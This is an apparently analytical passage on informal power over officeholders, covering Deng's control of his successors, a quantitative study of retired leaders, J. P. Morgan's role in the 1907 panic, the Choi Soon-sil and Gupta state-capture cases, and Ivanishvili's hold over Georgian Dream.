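Deng's power reportedly had a limit. According to Li Rui, a former secretary to Mao, Deng meant to depose Jiang too, but Chen Yun, Li Xiannian and Bo Yibo stopped him. Bo is said to have told Deng that he had already brought down Hua, Hu and Zhao and could not have his way a fourth time. The Diplomat cites no second witness for this account. If it is true, the one effective check on Deng in 1992 came from other old men whose influence, like his, rested mainly on seniority.

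### Measuring what a retired leader does to a successor

*In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang, Xi and Xie, 2024) tests whether retired leaders generally limit their successors' power. The full dataset covers 265 authoritarian regimes in 122 countries between 1950 and 2019. The main analysis excludes each regime's founder, who has no predecessor within the regime, and covers 127 regimes in 101 countries. The paper codes as leader whoever actually led the country, provided he held some senior post. It therefore lists Deng between Hua and Jiang Zemin and omits Hu Yaobang and Zhao. Deng counts as a retired leader only during Jiang Zemin's rule.

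#### The power index

The index compares how many publications mention the incumbent with how many mention his most prominent colleague. The counts come from Google Books. If $N_{it}$ is the number of publications in year $t$ that mention leader $i$, then

$$P_{it}=\ln\frac{N_{it}}{\max_j N_{jt}},$$

where $j$ runs over the country's other living politicians, except former chief executives. Leaving those out matters, because otherwise a famous predecessor's death would shrink the denominator and raise the index automatically. A leader with 3,000 publications whose best-known colleague has 1,000 scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Equal numbers give a score of 0.

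A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Here the average is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 1.39. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of them should lie within one standard deviation of the average, between –1.08 and 1.70. A leader at the bottom of that range appears in about a third as many publications as his top colleague, and a leader at the top appears in about five and a half times as many.

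#### Using deaths to isolate the effect

Regimes with living ex-leaders may differ from others in many ways. They may have stronger rules, for instance, or outgoing leaders may have picked weak successors. Jiang, Xi and Xie therefore compare each incumbent with himself, before and after his most powerful living predecessor dies:

$$P_{it}=\beta R_{it}+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\rho_k P_{i,t-k}+\gamma' X_{it}+\eta_i+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

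$R_{it}$ is the predecessor's average index during his own time in power, and falls to zero once no predecessor from the same regime is alive. $\eta_i$ controls for everything fixed about an incumbent, and $\tau_t$ for everything common to all incumbents in a given year. $X_{it}$ contains time in office, income and population. The three lagged terms allow power to carry over from one year to the next, so the long-run effect is larger than the immediate one. During an incumbent's tenure, $R_{it}$ changes only when a predecessor dies. About 72% of the deaths were from natural illness, and the result holds when the sample is restricted to natural deaths.

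An average living predecessor lowers the incumbent's index by about 0.24 points (17% of a standard deviation) in the first year and about 0.33 points (24%) in the long run. A leader with three times as many publications as his top colleague would drop to about 2.4 times as many, and eventually to 2.1. A leader in the middle of the distribution would fall to about the 43rd percentile and then the 40th. This effect is modest, and much weaker than Deng's hold over Jiang Zemin in 1992.

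Before a predecessor died, the incumbent's index was not already moving differently from other incumbents', and it rose in the years after the death. The effect is clearest in regimes built around a ruling party. The estimates for military and personal dictatorships are too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a sizeable one.

#### Appointments

Retired leaders seem to exert influence mainly through appointments. Incumbents with stronger predecessors had less personal control over senior appointments in the party and the military. When Jiang, Xi and Xie matched their data to lists of cabinet ministers, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a predecessor's strength was associated with a 6.6-point drop in the percentage of ministers whom the incumbent had brought into the cabinet for the first time. They found no consistent change in elections, legislatures or party competition.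 Jiang, Xi and Xie call this correlational evidence suggestive.

#### How far to trust the index

Mentions in publications measure fame, which is only loosely related to power. The index would miss a quiet patron who has a great deal of influence but few mentions. The counts behind the main results also come only from English-language publications, largely in American libraries. A version using some countries' own languages gives similar results, and the index tracks expert ratings of Russian politicians reasonably well. But once a famous old leader is gone, writers may turn to the incumbent instead, which would raise his index even if his power had not grown.

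The more serious problem is that comparisons within each incumbent's tenure show no clear effect when the outcome is either of two rival indices of leaders' power. One index relies on experts' judgements of how personal a leader's rule is, and the other on visible acts of consolidating power. Jiang, Xi and Xie argue that both are poor at catching changes from year to year. They may be right, but the main result still depends on their own measure.

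One of their placebo tests is also weaker than it looks. It replaces living predecessors with dead ones and finds an effect in the opposite direction, which they take as support. But for a given incumbent, the dead-predecessor measure can rise only when a predecessor dies, so the test largely repeats the original result in reverse. A second placebo test, which uses ex-leaders from a different regime in the same country, is more informative and shows no clear effect. Data on leaders' time in power provide some support beyond the book counts. Leaders who took office with a living predecessor from their own regime stayed in power about 4.7 years less than others in the same regime, although that comparison does not use the timing of deaths.

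### A restraint that depends on staying alive

Retired leaders can restrain a ruler without taking over his decisions. When President Miguel Alemán of Mexico considered a second term, which would have broken the country's one-term rule, the former president Lázaro Cárdenas, who held no office, rallied discontented members of the ruling party behind another candidate. Alemán backed down, and the rule survived. Deng used informal power to override the general secretaries, and according to Li Rui, other elders used theirs to restrain him. But by Jiang, Xi and Xie's rough conversion, an average living predecessor also adds 0.8 percentage points to a yearly coup risk of 5.2%.

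Such influence normally ends when the person dies or becomes incapacitated, though AI might change that, a possibility discussed later. Deng's choice of Hu Jintao is a partial exception. It held after Deng's death because living people knew of the decision and could insist on it. Deng died in February 1997, and Hu became general secretary in 2002, although Jiang Zemin may have preferred his own aide. Deng had got the Standing Committee to approve the choice, and in 1997 a retiring member, Qiao Shi, told senior party members about it. Fewsmith thinks this stopped Jiang from backing out of the commitment.

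Jiang then followed Deng's example. He stayed on as chair of the military commission for a time after Hu took over, and he filled the Standing Committee with his own protégés. Hu never managed to appoint his own followers as the commission's vice-chairs. Ten years after Jiang stepped down as general secretary, at least three of the seven members of the new Standing Committee came from his network.

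Xi Jinping, who succeeded Hu in 2012, ended the elders' interference while Jiang was still alive. His anti-corruption campaign brought down Zhou Yongkang, a retired Standing Committee member Jiang had backed, and both military vice-chairs Jiang had promoted. Fewsmith believes Jiang and other retired leaders must have been consulted about Zhou's prosecution. If so, they helped start a campaign that removed the appointees through whom they had kept their influence.

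## J. P. Morgan and the Panic of 1907

J. Pierpont Morgan (1837–1913) was a New York banker who held no public office but did much of the work of a central bank for about two and a half weeks in October and November 1907. Unlike Cosimo and Deng, who dominated through the people they put into office, Morgan did not need to choose the officials he dealt with. Those officials needed him because the United States had no public body responsible for lending to banks in a panic.

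### A country without a lender of last resort

A bank lends out much of what its depositors give it, so even a sound bank can fail if they all ask for cash at once. A lender of last resort prevents this by lending to banks that are short of cash but solvent, meaning that their assets exceed their debts.

The nearest thing to a central bank in New York was the Clearing House, a private association through which banks settled payments with one another. It examined members in trouble and lent to them, but most trust companies were not members. Trust companies had begun by managing estates, and by 1907 they took deposits and did most of what banks did. *Lessons from the Panic of 1907* (Tallman and Moen, 1990) reports that their assets in New York had more than tripled in ten years to nearly $1.4 billion, compared with $1.8 billion at national banks. *The Panic of 1907* (Moen and Tallman, 2015)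 notes that they held only about 5% of deposits in cash, compared with 25% at national banks. They also lent heavily to stockbrokers, so a run on them could soon spread to the stock exchange.

Cash was already scarce. Money left New York every autumn to pay for moving the harvest, and nobody had a quick legal way to increase the currency supply. The country had also exported $30 million in gold that summer.

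On 16 October two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from banks linked to the two men. The Clearing House declared the banks sound, lent to them and forced both men out, which stopped the runs. Then news broke that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse.

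### Which institutions to save

On 21 October the Clearing House refused to help Knickerbocker because it reserved its resources for members. Morgan asked Benjamin Strong, a young banker, to examine Knickerbocker's books, but Strong could not tell in the time available whether the company was solvent. Morgan refused to help, and Tallman and Moen write that his refusal kept others from offering substantial aid. Knickerbocker paid out about $8 million the next day and then closed its doors.

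Runs then spread to other trust companies, above all the Trust Company of America. Strong began examining its assets after two in the morning on 23 October and reported that afternoon that the company was basically sound. Morgan got it about $3 million just before closing time. Over two weeks it paid out $47.5 million, most of its deposits, and survived.

No public official had the power to make these decisions. New York's superintendent of banks hired 52 extra examiners during the crisis, but their examinations did not provide the trust companies with cash. Each bank was legally free to decide whether to lend, but in practice the other banks waited for Morgan.

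Morgan's reasons for refusing to help the Knickerbocker Trust are disputed. Moen and Rodgers (2022), in *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic*, compared Morgan's records of earlier deals with the findings of the committees that examined firms seeking help. Six firms applied to him, and he turned down only Knickerbocker, whose own directors had found it solvent. But Knickerbocker's president, Charles Barney, had once drawn Morgan into a salmon-canning venture by suggesting that a rival firm would join it. The rival stayed out, and Morgan lost $217,184, or 43% of his stake. The president of the Trust Company of America, by contrast, had helped one of Morgan's railroads acquire a valuable line.

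Morgan later told Congress that "a man I do not trust could not get money from me", but one refusal among six decisions is too little evidence to tell whether past dealings or timing mattered more. Knickerbocker asked for help before anyone had seen the effects of its closure, and Moen and Tallman write that Morgan changed his mind once the runs spread. Moen and Rodgers note that Knickerbocker reopened as a solvent company in March 1908, but it had $2.4 million of new capital by then, so its reopening does not prove that it was solvent in October. Whatever his reasons, Morgan had published no rule on what a bank had to show to get help.

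### Public money and private decisions

By 24 October brokers could hardly borrow at any interest rate, and one bid of 60% found no lender. The president of the stock exchange called James Stillman of National City Bank for help, and Stillman sent him to Morgan. Morgan had him announce that $25 million was available, and brokers borrowed $18.95 million of it that day. The next day Morgan, a private banker, set terms for lending to the country's main stock market. Borrowers could use a second pool of money only for cash purchases, and Morgan held back part of it until the afternoon.

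Some of the money behind these loans may have been public. George Cortelyou, the Treasury secretary, had placed $25 million of government funds in New York's national banks that morning. The law gave him authority over these deposits but limited them to national banks and prohibited their direct use in the stock market. Cortelyou later told a congressional committee that the Treasury had not specified how the banks should use the money and that the leading financiers had decided where it was most needed. He could not remember how much each bank had received. Tallman and Moen conclude that Morgan in effect controlled nearly all the money used against the panic.

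The banks had cash of their own, but lending it would have pushed their reserves below the legal minimum, so the government's deposits plausibly paid for the rescue of the exchange. The arrangement technically complied with the law but defeated its purpose. Cortelyou raised no objection, so it does not show that Morgan overrode him. Cortelyou could have withheld the deposits, but he had no staff or legal power to distribute them as Morgan did.

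Tallman and Moen's conclusion also needs qualifying, because the lending Morgan organised was smaller than other sources of relief. According to Moen and Rodgers, he organised about $96 million in emergency lending. Clearing houses across the country issued $458 million in certificates and notes that could be used in place of cash, although they had no clear legal authority to issue them. Gold imports and other additions to the money supply came to $220 million. The books of Morgan's firm record direct pledges of only about $1.5 million, less than 2% of what he organised, although the press credited him with putting in $50 million of his own.

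Morgan's influence rested on his connections and reputation rather than on his own money. His firm had brought hundreds of banks, insurers and wealthy individuals into joint purchases of securities, and he knew whom he could trust. Other bankers would risk money on his judgement, so he was hard to replace in a crisis. His influence may also have helped people he knew. Moen and Rodgers found that, after the rescue announcements, yields on riskier railroad bonds rose by 0.16 percentage points if Morgan had underwritten them and by 0.36 points if another banker had. They attribute the difference to investors expecting Morgan to help his own clients. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only five bonds and a second version of the test gave weak statistical support.

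Morgan could not command everyone. He failed to persuade the trust companies to support the Trust Company of America early on, and the Banque de France turned down his request for gold. According to Tallman and Moen, the trust company presidents agreed to lend $25 million to their struggling rivals only on 4 November, after several nights of negotiation. Moen and Rodgers instead list a loan of $6 million on 6 November, so it is uncertain how much the presidents provided. The decision was legally theirs, and their earlier refusals had stood. Morgan changed the outcome by assembling them and keeping them negotiating until they agreed to act together.

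### The steel purchase and the President

The brokerage Moore and Schley had borrowed $25 million, with shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company as security. If it had to sell those shares to repay its loans, their price would collapse. Morgan backed a plan for United States Steel, a company closely tied to his firm, to buy the shares with its own bonds, which would save the brokerage without using cash, which was scarce.

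The plan also served private interests. US Steel would absorb a competitor, and the brokerage's senior partner was the brother-in-law of George Baker, the head of First National Bank, who was running the rescue with Morgan and Stillman. The purchase was formally US Steel's decision, and Morgan's role in it is the clearest case of decisive influence in the episode. According to Moen and Rodgers, the company's finance committee recommended against the purchase, and Morgan overruled the committee.

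The federal government could still have challenged the purchase under antitrust law. On 4 November Elbert Gary and Henry Clay Frick of US Steel called on President Theodore Roosevelt, who described the visit to his attorney general in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles J. Bonaparte* (1907). The Public printed the full text in *The President and the Steel Trust* (1909). The two men told Roosevelt that an important firm, which they did not name, would fail that week without help. They said the purchase would bring US Steel little benefit and leave its share of the country's steel properties below 60%, and that they would not go ahead if he told them it was wrong. Roosevelt answered that he felt it "no public duty of mine to interpose any objection".

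Roosevelt therefore kept the final decision, and there is no evidence that anyone overrode him. But he decided under a deadline, relied on facts the buyer supplied, and did not know which firm he was saving.

In January 1909 the Senate asked the attorney general to prosecute US Steel or explain why he had not. Roosevelt replied that he was personally responsible for every detail and told the attorney general not to give reasons. Senator Charles Culberson objected that "the law was violated just the same". The Senate could question Roosevelt and his attorney general because they were public officials accountable for an official decision, whereas Morgan had made no such decision.

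### The Pujo inquiry

A House subcommittee led by Arsène Pujo of Louisiana investigated an alleged "money trust", a small group said to control the country's credit. Its lawyer, Samuel Untermyer, questioned leading financiers in public hearings, including Morgan in 1912. The subcommittee traced share ownership, mergers, directorships and joint purchases of new securities.

The House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) records that banks refused to give the committee information, citing a federal statute. The House passed a bill to change that statute, but the Senate did not. The President declined to order the comptroller, who supervised national banks, to obtain the information. The committee reported in February 1913 without finishing its investigation or obtaining all the information it wanted.

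The Pujo Committee's best-known result was a count of the directorships held by men from Morgan's firm and a few allied New York banks and trust companies. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and critic of the bankers, reproduced the count in *Other People's Money*.

| Type of company | Directorships | Companies | Resources or capitalisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banks and trust companies | 118 | 34 | $2.679 billion |
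| Insurance | 30 | 10 | $2.293 billion |
| Transport | 105 | 32 | $11.784 billion |
| Production and trade | 63 | 24 | $3.339 billion |
| Public utilities | 25 | 12 | $2.150 billion |
| Total | 341 | 112 | $22.245 billion |

The majority report found a "vast and growing concentration of control of money and credit", as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Pujo Committee*. Morgan denied this in his testimony. The count of directorships alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because shared directors do not prove joint control. The bankers held about three seats per company on average, and the total included a company's full value even if they held only one. The total also counts some wealth twice, since banks and insurers owned railroad securities. To show control, the committee would have needed cases in which bankers on a board prevailed over the other directors.

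The bankers' conduct was better evidence. The committee listed large security issues that the leading firms had bought together, and described a rule of "banking ethics" that suppressed competition between them. It treated testimony from Baker, from Jacob Schiff, who headed a rival investment bank, and from other witnesses as admissions of concentration. Even so, cooperating to sell bonds is a narrower power than running 112 companies.

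### What happened when bankers left the boards

Congress responded with the Clayton Antitrust Act of 1914, which restricted shared directorships. Section 10, which took effect in 1921, barred investment bankers from the boards of railroads whose securities they underwrote (bought for resale to investors). The rule applied to board seats, so it could limit a banker's influence as a director but not as a lender or trusted adviser.

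Bankers with board seats could enrich themselves at a company's expense, but they could also monitor managers, replace bad ones and reassure investors. In *Did J.P. Morgan's Men Add Value?*, DeLong (1991) argues that they did add value, and that a substantial share of it may have come from directing capital to better uses. He points to Germany and Japan, which grew exceptionally fast with similar institutions. In *What did Morgan's Men really do?*, Hannah (2007) is more sceptical and traces part of Morgan's high profits to deals with conflicts of interest that were already illegal in London.

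Comparing companies with and without bankers on their boards can mislead, because bankers may have picked the better companies. Section 10 of the Clayton Act provided a cleaner test, since it forced bankers off railroad boards whatever the railroads' prospects. *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early Twentieth Century United States* (Frydman and Hilt, 2017) compares railroads with close ties to their underwriters and railroads with weaker ties. After the ban took effect, the closely tied railroads invested less, borrowed less, lost market value and paid more for outside funds. Industrial companies, which Section 10 did not cover, showed no such change.

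The ban therefore did harm, at least to railroads. Frydman and Hilt caution, on the LSE blog, that their result may apply mainly where investors have weak legal protection, as they did in the 1920s. They also found that railroads gained from another part of the law, which prohibited self-dealing in equipment contracts. These findings don't show whether the ban reduced the government's dependence on bankers, which was the problem in 1907.

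### Replacing a private function with a public one

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 addressed that dependence by creating a public system that could lend in a panic, so the next Treasury secretary would not need a private banker to do it. The Act did not forbid Morgan's firm to organise rescues. The new system could also create reserves, whereas Morgan had only moved existing ones from one institution to another.

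Moen and Tallman argue that the Clearing House bankers also came to see more value in a central bank, because the panic had taken hold among trust companies that their association did not cover. Strong, who had examined the trust companies' books for Morgan, became the first head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He made similar judgements there, but in a post with legal powers and a procedure for replacing him.

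The state reduced its dependence on Morgan by building its own capacity, and it had six years of relative calm in which to do so. Industrial output fell by 17% in 1908 after the panic, but the economy recovered in little more than a year, and no comparable panic struck before Congress acted. If one had struck in 1910, the government would probably have had to turn to Morgan again, and after his death in 1913 there might have been nobody with the standing to take his place. A government that relies on a private satellite network in wartime, or on an AI model that improves every few months, may not have six years to build its own capacity.

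Public capacity also has to keep up with the private institutions it backs. The 2008 crisis centred on investment banks, which could not borrow directly from the Federal Reserve, just as the trust companies of 1907 had been outside the Clearing House. The Federal Reserve lent the money to rescue one of them, Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan Chase, the successor to Morgan's firm, bought it.

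## Presidents' private confidants: Choi Soon-sil and the Gupta brothers

Choi Soon-sil was a friend of Park Geun-hye, president of South Korea from 2013 to 2017. Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta were businessmen close to Jacob Zuma, president of South Africa from 2009 to 2018. None of them held public office. Korean courts established much of what Choi did. The main findings against the Guptas come from an inquiry, which cannot convict anyone, and the brothers and Zuma deny wrongdoing.

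Morgan had connections that any government would have needed in a panic, whereas Choi and the Guptas depended on the goodwill of one president.

### What Choi did through Park

Choi had known Park since the 1970s. From early 2013 a presidential secretary sent her government papers, including draft speeches, personnel files and material for cabinet meetings. Choi edited some of them and changed the president's schedule. She also recommended people for public posts, some of whom were appointed.

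Choi's influence extended to private companies. Park had an aide ask large companies to fund two new foundations, Mir for culture and K-Sports for sport. The companies paid 77.4 billion won, nearly $70 million. Park and Choi then decided who ran the foundations and how they operated, and the donors had no say.

It is hard to tell whether Choi had decisive influence over Park, because no well-documented dispute shows Park wanting one thing and Choi getting another. Her influence over people who deferred to Park is clearer. Company directors were legally free to refuse a donation, and officials could have chosen other candidates, but they were responding to what looked like the president's own wishes, so Choi could get her way with them without overruling Park.

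Korean media began reporting on the foundations in the summer of 2016. On 24 October the broadcaster JTBC revealed that it had a tablet computer containing speech drafts that Choi had received before Park gave the speeches. Park apologised the next day and admitted that Choi had helped with speeches. Huge weekly protests followed. On 9 December the National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes to 56, which suspended her powers until the Constitutional Court decided the case.

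### The duty Park broke

The court removed Park on 10 March 2017. All eight judges agreed that she had "gravely" violated the law and the constitution, according to the Bangkok Post's *A look at constitutional court ruling on Park*. TK (2017), a lawyer who blogs about Korea, translated the opinion the court read from the bench that day.

No law prohibited a president from asking a friend for advice, so the court relied on duties that came with Park's office. South Korea's constitution makes public officials servants of the whole people, and the court held that Park broke this duty by using her powers for Choi's private gain. It also held that she infringed companies' property rights and their freedom to run their own affairs by pressing them for money, and that she breached her duty of confidentiality by letting secret papers reach Choi. The court would have had much weaker grounds for ruling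 against Park if Choi had given honest advice, seen no secret papers and taken no money.

Several other charges failed. According to DOAM's *Constitutional Court decides to oust Park* (2017), the court could not conclude with certainty that Park had punished civil servants in the culture ministry for the reasons the National Assembly alleged. The court also rejected objections that the Assembly had held no debate and that one of the court's nine seats was vacant.

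A breach of duty had to be grave to justify removing a president. In 2004 the court had found that President Roh Moo-hyun broke the law, but it kept him in office because his violations were not grave enough. In Park's case the judges gave weight to concealment. She had hidden Choi's role and denied it whenever suspicions arose, which kept the legislature and the press from doing their work. She had also promised to cooperate with investigators and then refused to be questioned.

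The criminal case against Choi also relied on Park's position, because bribery and abuse of power are normally crimes of public officials in Korean law. The courts convicted Choi as Park's accomplice, and in 2020 the Supreme Court upheld her 18-year sentence. Park received 20 years for her part in the affair. President Moon Jae-in pardoned Park in December 2021 but did not pardon Choi.

### The Guptas and the finance ministry

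In March 2016 Mcebisi Jonas, South Africa's deputy finance minister, said publicly that the Guptas had offered to make him finance minister. By his account, the president's son Duduzane drove him to the family's house in October 2015, where Ajay Gupta told him the family had made 6 billion rand from dealings with the government and wanted at least 2 billion more. Jonas said that when he refused, Gupta offered him 600 million rand (about $44 million) and 600,000 rand in cash on the spot, according to Quartz's *What the “State Capture” report tells us about Zuma, the Guptas*.

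Vytjie Mentor, a former member of parliament, made a similar allegation about events in 2010. She said the family offered her the ministry of public enterprises if she would stop the national airline from flying to India. DW's *How the Guptas 'captured' South Africa* notes that the family had links to an Indian airline. Mentor said Zuma was in the house when the family made the offer.

On 9 December 2015, weeks after the alleged offer to Jonas, Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and replaced him with Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. Markets fell sharply, and four days later, under pressure from business and his own party, Zuma gave the post to Pravin Gordhan.

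Zuma said Nene was leaving for a job at a new development bank run by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Raymond Zondo, the judge who led the later inquiry, rejected this explanation. The bank had advertised no such job, and Zuma had no authority to offer one. Zondo concluded that Zuma "would do anything that the Guptas wanted him to do", the Mail & Guardian reported.

The dismissal alone is weaker evidence of Gupta influence than that sentence suggests, because Zuma may have had his own reason to remove Nene. Zuma wanted to buy nuclear power stations, and Nene had resisted the cost. Zondo's own chapter, *The Attempted Capture of the National Treasury*, covers a meeting about the nuclear deal on 8 December, the day before the dismissal. Jonas's account, if true, is better evidence, because private businessmen were offering a cabinet post that was not yet vacant.

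### How access to one person reaches many posts

A president usually appoints ministers, and ministers have a large say in who sits on the boards of state companies. The boards help choose the executives, who award contracts. If one minister fills twelve seats on each of six boards, for example, an outsider who can get a friend made minister gains influence over 72 seats without knowing any of the board candidates. Board members who object risk the minister's displeasure, and the president can sack the minister.

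Zondo found this pattern at Transnet, the state freight company. According to the Mail & Guardian, he concluded that the Guptas had captured it by taking over its board and top management and weakening its internal controls. Zuma, two of his ministers and leaders of the ruling African National Congress (ANC) had supported the appointments. Zondo recommended that the authorities investigate Salim Essa, a Gupta associate, over contracts from 2012 to 2016 that led to at least R7.34 billion in kickbacks. The kickbacks went to companies that Essa or the Guptas controlled, according to Daily Maverick's *Unaccountable 00047* (2026).

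Similar methods worked without the Guptas at the centre. In the State Capture Commission's *State Capture Established*, Zondo describes how, after Tom Moyane became head of the tax service, long-serving staff lost their jobs, compliant people replaced them, and the service broke up the units that checked whether taxpayers obeyed the law. The consulting firm Bain also played a part.

The Treasury held out for longer. According to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022), Zondo called its survival "almost a miracle" and credited officials who resisted, along with the end of Zuma's term. Those officials had allies in the financial markets, where investors reacted immediately to a bad Treasury appointment, while a bad appointment to a railway board might go unnoticed for years.

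Even so, in March 2017 Zuma dismissed both Gordhan and Jonas. *Betrayal of the Promise*, a report by South African academics, describes this reshuffle as one of the public moments of a "silent coup" by a shadow state. The idea of a shadow state resembles Claus's "shadow system", but here private businessmen could allegedly use the president's appointment powers instead of having to win over officials one by one.

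### How investigators got to the Guptas

South Africa's constitution empowers the Public Protector, an ombudsman, to investigate misconduct in state affairs. As Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela received complaints that the Guptas were influencing appointments and winning state business in return. Her report, *State of Capture* (2016), examined Zuma's conduct mainly under the Executive Ethics Code, which binds the president and ministers. She also invoked an anti-corruption statute over the alleged offer to Mentor. The ethics code placed no duties on the Guptas, but it still gave her a way to investigate their influence.

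Madonsela's main remedy was a judicial commission of inquiry. The president normally appoints such commissions, so she required the chief justice to choose the judge. The Constitutional Court had ruled earlier that year, in a case about public spending on Zuma's private home, that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside. Zuma challenged her remedy in court and lost. The commission was set up in January 2018, nearly 15 months after her report, and Zondo delivered the last volume of its findings in June 2022.

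### Why one removal took months and the other took years

Park lost office four and a half months after the JTBC broadcast, while Zuma stayed in office for 23 months after Jonas went public. South Korea's checks worked quickly once people knew about Choi, but secrecy had kept them from operating during the more than three years she had been reading state papers before the broadcast. In South Africa, much of the story was already public, and the people who could have acted declined to.

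Zondo's report describes events in Parliament going back to 2011. In 2016 a committee refused to open an enquiry, and that September Parliament rejected an opposition motion to investigate. The committee on public enterprises agreed to an enquiry only in May 2017. Zondo writes that the ANC's majority let it effectively control oversight of the executive, and that there was substantial evidence the party had received money from companies alleged to have won contracts corruptly.

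The formal hurdles do not explain the difference, because each opposition needed about a fifth of the ruling party to defect. South Korea required a two-thirds vote to impeach, but Park's party held a minority of seats. South Africa's parliament could remove a president with a simple majority, but Zuma's party held a large majority. The table compares Park's impeachment vote with the no-confidence vote against Zuma on 8 August 2017, both held by secret ballot.

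| | Park, December 2016 | Zuma, August 2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seats in the chamber | 300 | 400 |
| Votes needed | 200 | 201 |
| Seats held by the president's party | 128 | 249 |
| Defectors needed if all others voted for removal | 28 (22%) | 50 (20%) |
| Votes for removal | 234 | 177 |
| Minimum number of defectors | 62 (48%) | 26 (10%) |

At least 62 of Park's own party voted against her. For Zuma the minimum was 26, about half of what the opposition needed.

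Several things probably made Park's party readier to abandon her than Zuma's was to abandon him. Park had admitted part of the story herself, and documents supported the rest. She could not run again, and her party faced a presidential election within a year or so. Most Korean legislators also represented a district whose voters could punish them, whereas South African members of parliament owed their seats to a party list and would lose them if the party expelled them. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

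The ANC eventually removed Zuma for its own reasons. It elected Cyril Ramaphosa as party leader in December 2017, and the new leadership told Zuma to resign as president, which he did in February 2018.

### While the president stays

A president who cannot be removed can keep using the powers that the outsider depends on. Zuma dismissed the two Treasury officials most associated with resistance and fought the inquiry in court. The delay in removing him also gave suspects time to leave, and the Guptas were abroad by the time South Africa had a government willing to pursue them. Korean prosecutors, by contrast, detained Choi within days of the tablet report, while Park was still president.

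Some measures applied to the Guptas directly. South Africa's big banks closed the accounts of their company Oakbay in 2016, while Zuma was still president. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned the three brothers and Essa. Neither step required anyone to remove a president or prove a breach of official duty. But private banks and a foreign government made these decisions for their own reasons, and South African voters had no control over them.

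Extradition has failed so far. Police in Dubai arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta in June 2022, and South Africa sent a formal request the next month. A Dubai court refused it on 13 February 2023, but South Africa learned of the decision only in April. The court reasoned that the United Arab Emirates could prosecute the money-laundering charge itself and that the warrant for fraud had been cancelled. According to Daily Maverick's *SA’s Gupta extradition flop now dulls UAE’s shiny approach* (2026), South Africa's acting police minister said in September 2026 that the two brothers were believed to be in India and that Interpol's notices for their arrest were still active. Essa was in Dubai in May 2026, and prosecutors had never charged him over the commission's findings.

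Prosecutors have had more success with people and companies that stayed in South Africa. In October 2026 a Johannesburg court convicted two directors and three companies linked to the Guptas of fraud and money laundering involving R107.5 million from trusts meant to pay for repairing land after mining. The judge has postponed sentencing to 21 April 2027, according to The Citizen's *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing* (2026).

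In November 2026 a minister said that the government had recovered R17.2 billion linked to state capture, that fifteen cases were in court, and that six had finished, all with convictions (SAnews, *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture*, 2026). The announcement does not break down the R17.2 billion. The prosecutors' asset forfeiture unit gave a narrower count of R8.3 billion, of which R3.68 billion had gone to victims (SAnews, *SIU, AFU successes underscore government's anti-corruption stance*).

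Changes to the rules have been slower. Of the 60 actions Ramaphosa promised in response to the commission, the government counts 34 as complete or substantially complete. *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report* (Grange, 2026) reports that the independent agency against procurement corruption that Zondo wanted did not exist in August 2026. The Constitutional Court has since struck down the 2024 procurement law because parliament adopted it improperly, so four of the promised actions need new legislation. Zondo said in 2023 that parliament would still be unable to stop another group from doing what the Guptas had done.

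## Bidzina Ivanishvili and the laws against oligarchs

Bidzina Ivanishvili (born 1956) is the richest man in Georgia and the founder of Georgian Dream, the party that has governed the country since 2012. He was prime minister for 13 months. His only other state office was a seat in parliament, which he gave up after about two weeks. Choi and the Guptas each depended on one president, but Ivanishvili still chooses his party's candidate for prime minister after four of his successors have left the post, one of them twice.

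Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova have all drafted laws against "oligarchs", very rich people with strong influence over politics. These laws impose duties based on wealth and influence rather than office, so they could in principle apply to someone like Ivanishvili.

### Thirteen months in state office

Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s. When he launched his party in April 2012, he was a French citizen and could not legally chair it, so a lawyer, Manana Kobakhidze, became its nominal chairperson (Civil.ge, *Ivanishvili's Political Party Launched*, 2012). The constitution did allow him to be prime minister. In February 2013, while he held that office, the party elected him honorary chairman because he still could not legally chair it (Kirtskhalia, *Bidzina Ivanishvili elected Georgian Dream honorary chairman*, 2013).

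| Period | Ivanishvili's main post | Prime ministers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 – November 2013 | Prime minister | Ivanishvili |
| November 2013 – April 2018 | None | Garibashvili, Kvirikashvili |
| April 2018 – January 2021 | Party chairman | Kvirikashvili, Bakhtadze, Gakharia |
| January 2021 – December 2023 | None | Gakharia, Garibashvili |
| Since December 2023 | Honorary party chairman | Garibashvili, Kobakhidze |

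Ivanishvili's honorary post now carries real power. New party rules made its holder the party's "main political advisor", according to Caucasus Watch's *Ivanishvili's New Role in Georgian Politics*. He also nominates the party's candidate for prime minister, whom a political council then approves. The council consists of Ivanishvili and 15 members elected by the party congress, according to Report's *Ivanishvili to nominate Georgian PM* (2024). He can also call an extraordinary congress.

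The honorary chairmanship is a formal office, but a party one, so the checks on public office do not apply to it.

In November 2024 Ivanishvili nominated the sitting prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, for another term, and the council "fully supported" him, according to Civil.ge's *Ivanishvili, GD to Keep Figureheads Unchanged*. The nomination did not test Ivanishvili's power, but Civil.ge considered it almost impossible that the council would ever reject his candidate.

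### Evidence from jobs, money and quarrels

Ivanishvili announced Irakli Garibashvili as his successor shortly before resigning in 2013. Garibashvili and the next prime minister, Giorgi Kvirikashvili, had both held leading positions in Ivanishvili's companies. Vakhtang Gomelauri, who once headed Ivanishvili's bodyguards, ran the State Security Service from 2015 to 2019 and then became interior minister, according to Transparency International Georgia's *Is Georgia a Captured State?*.

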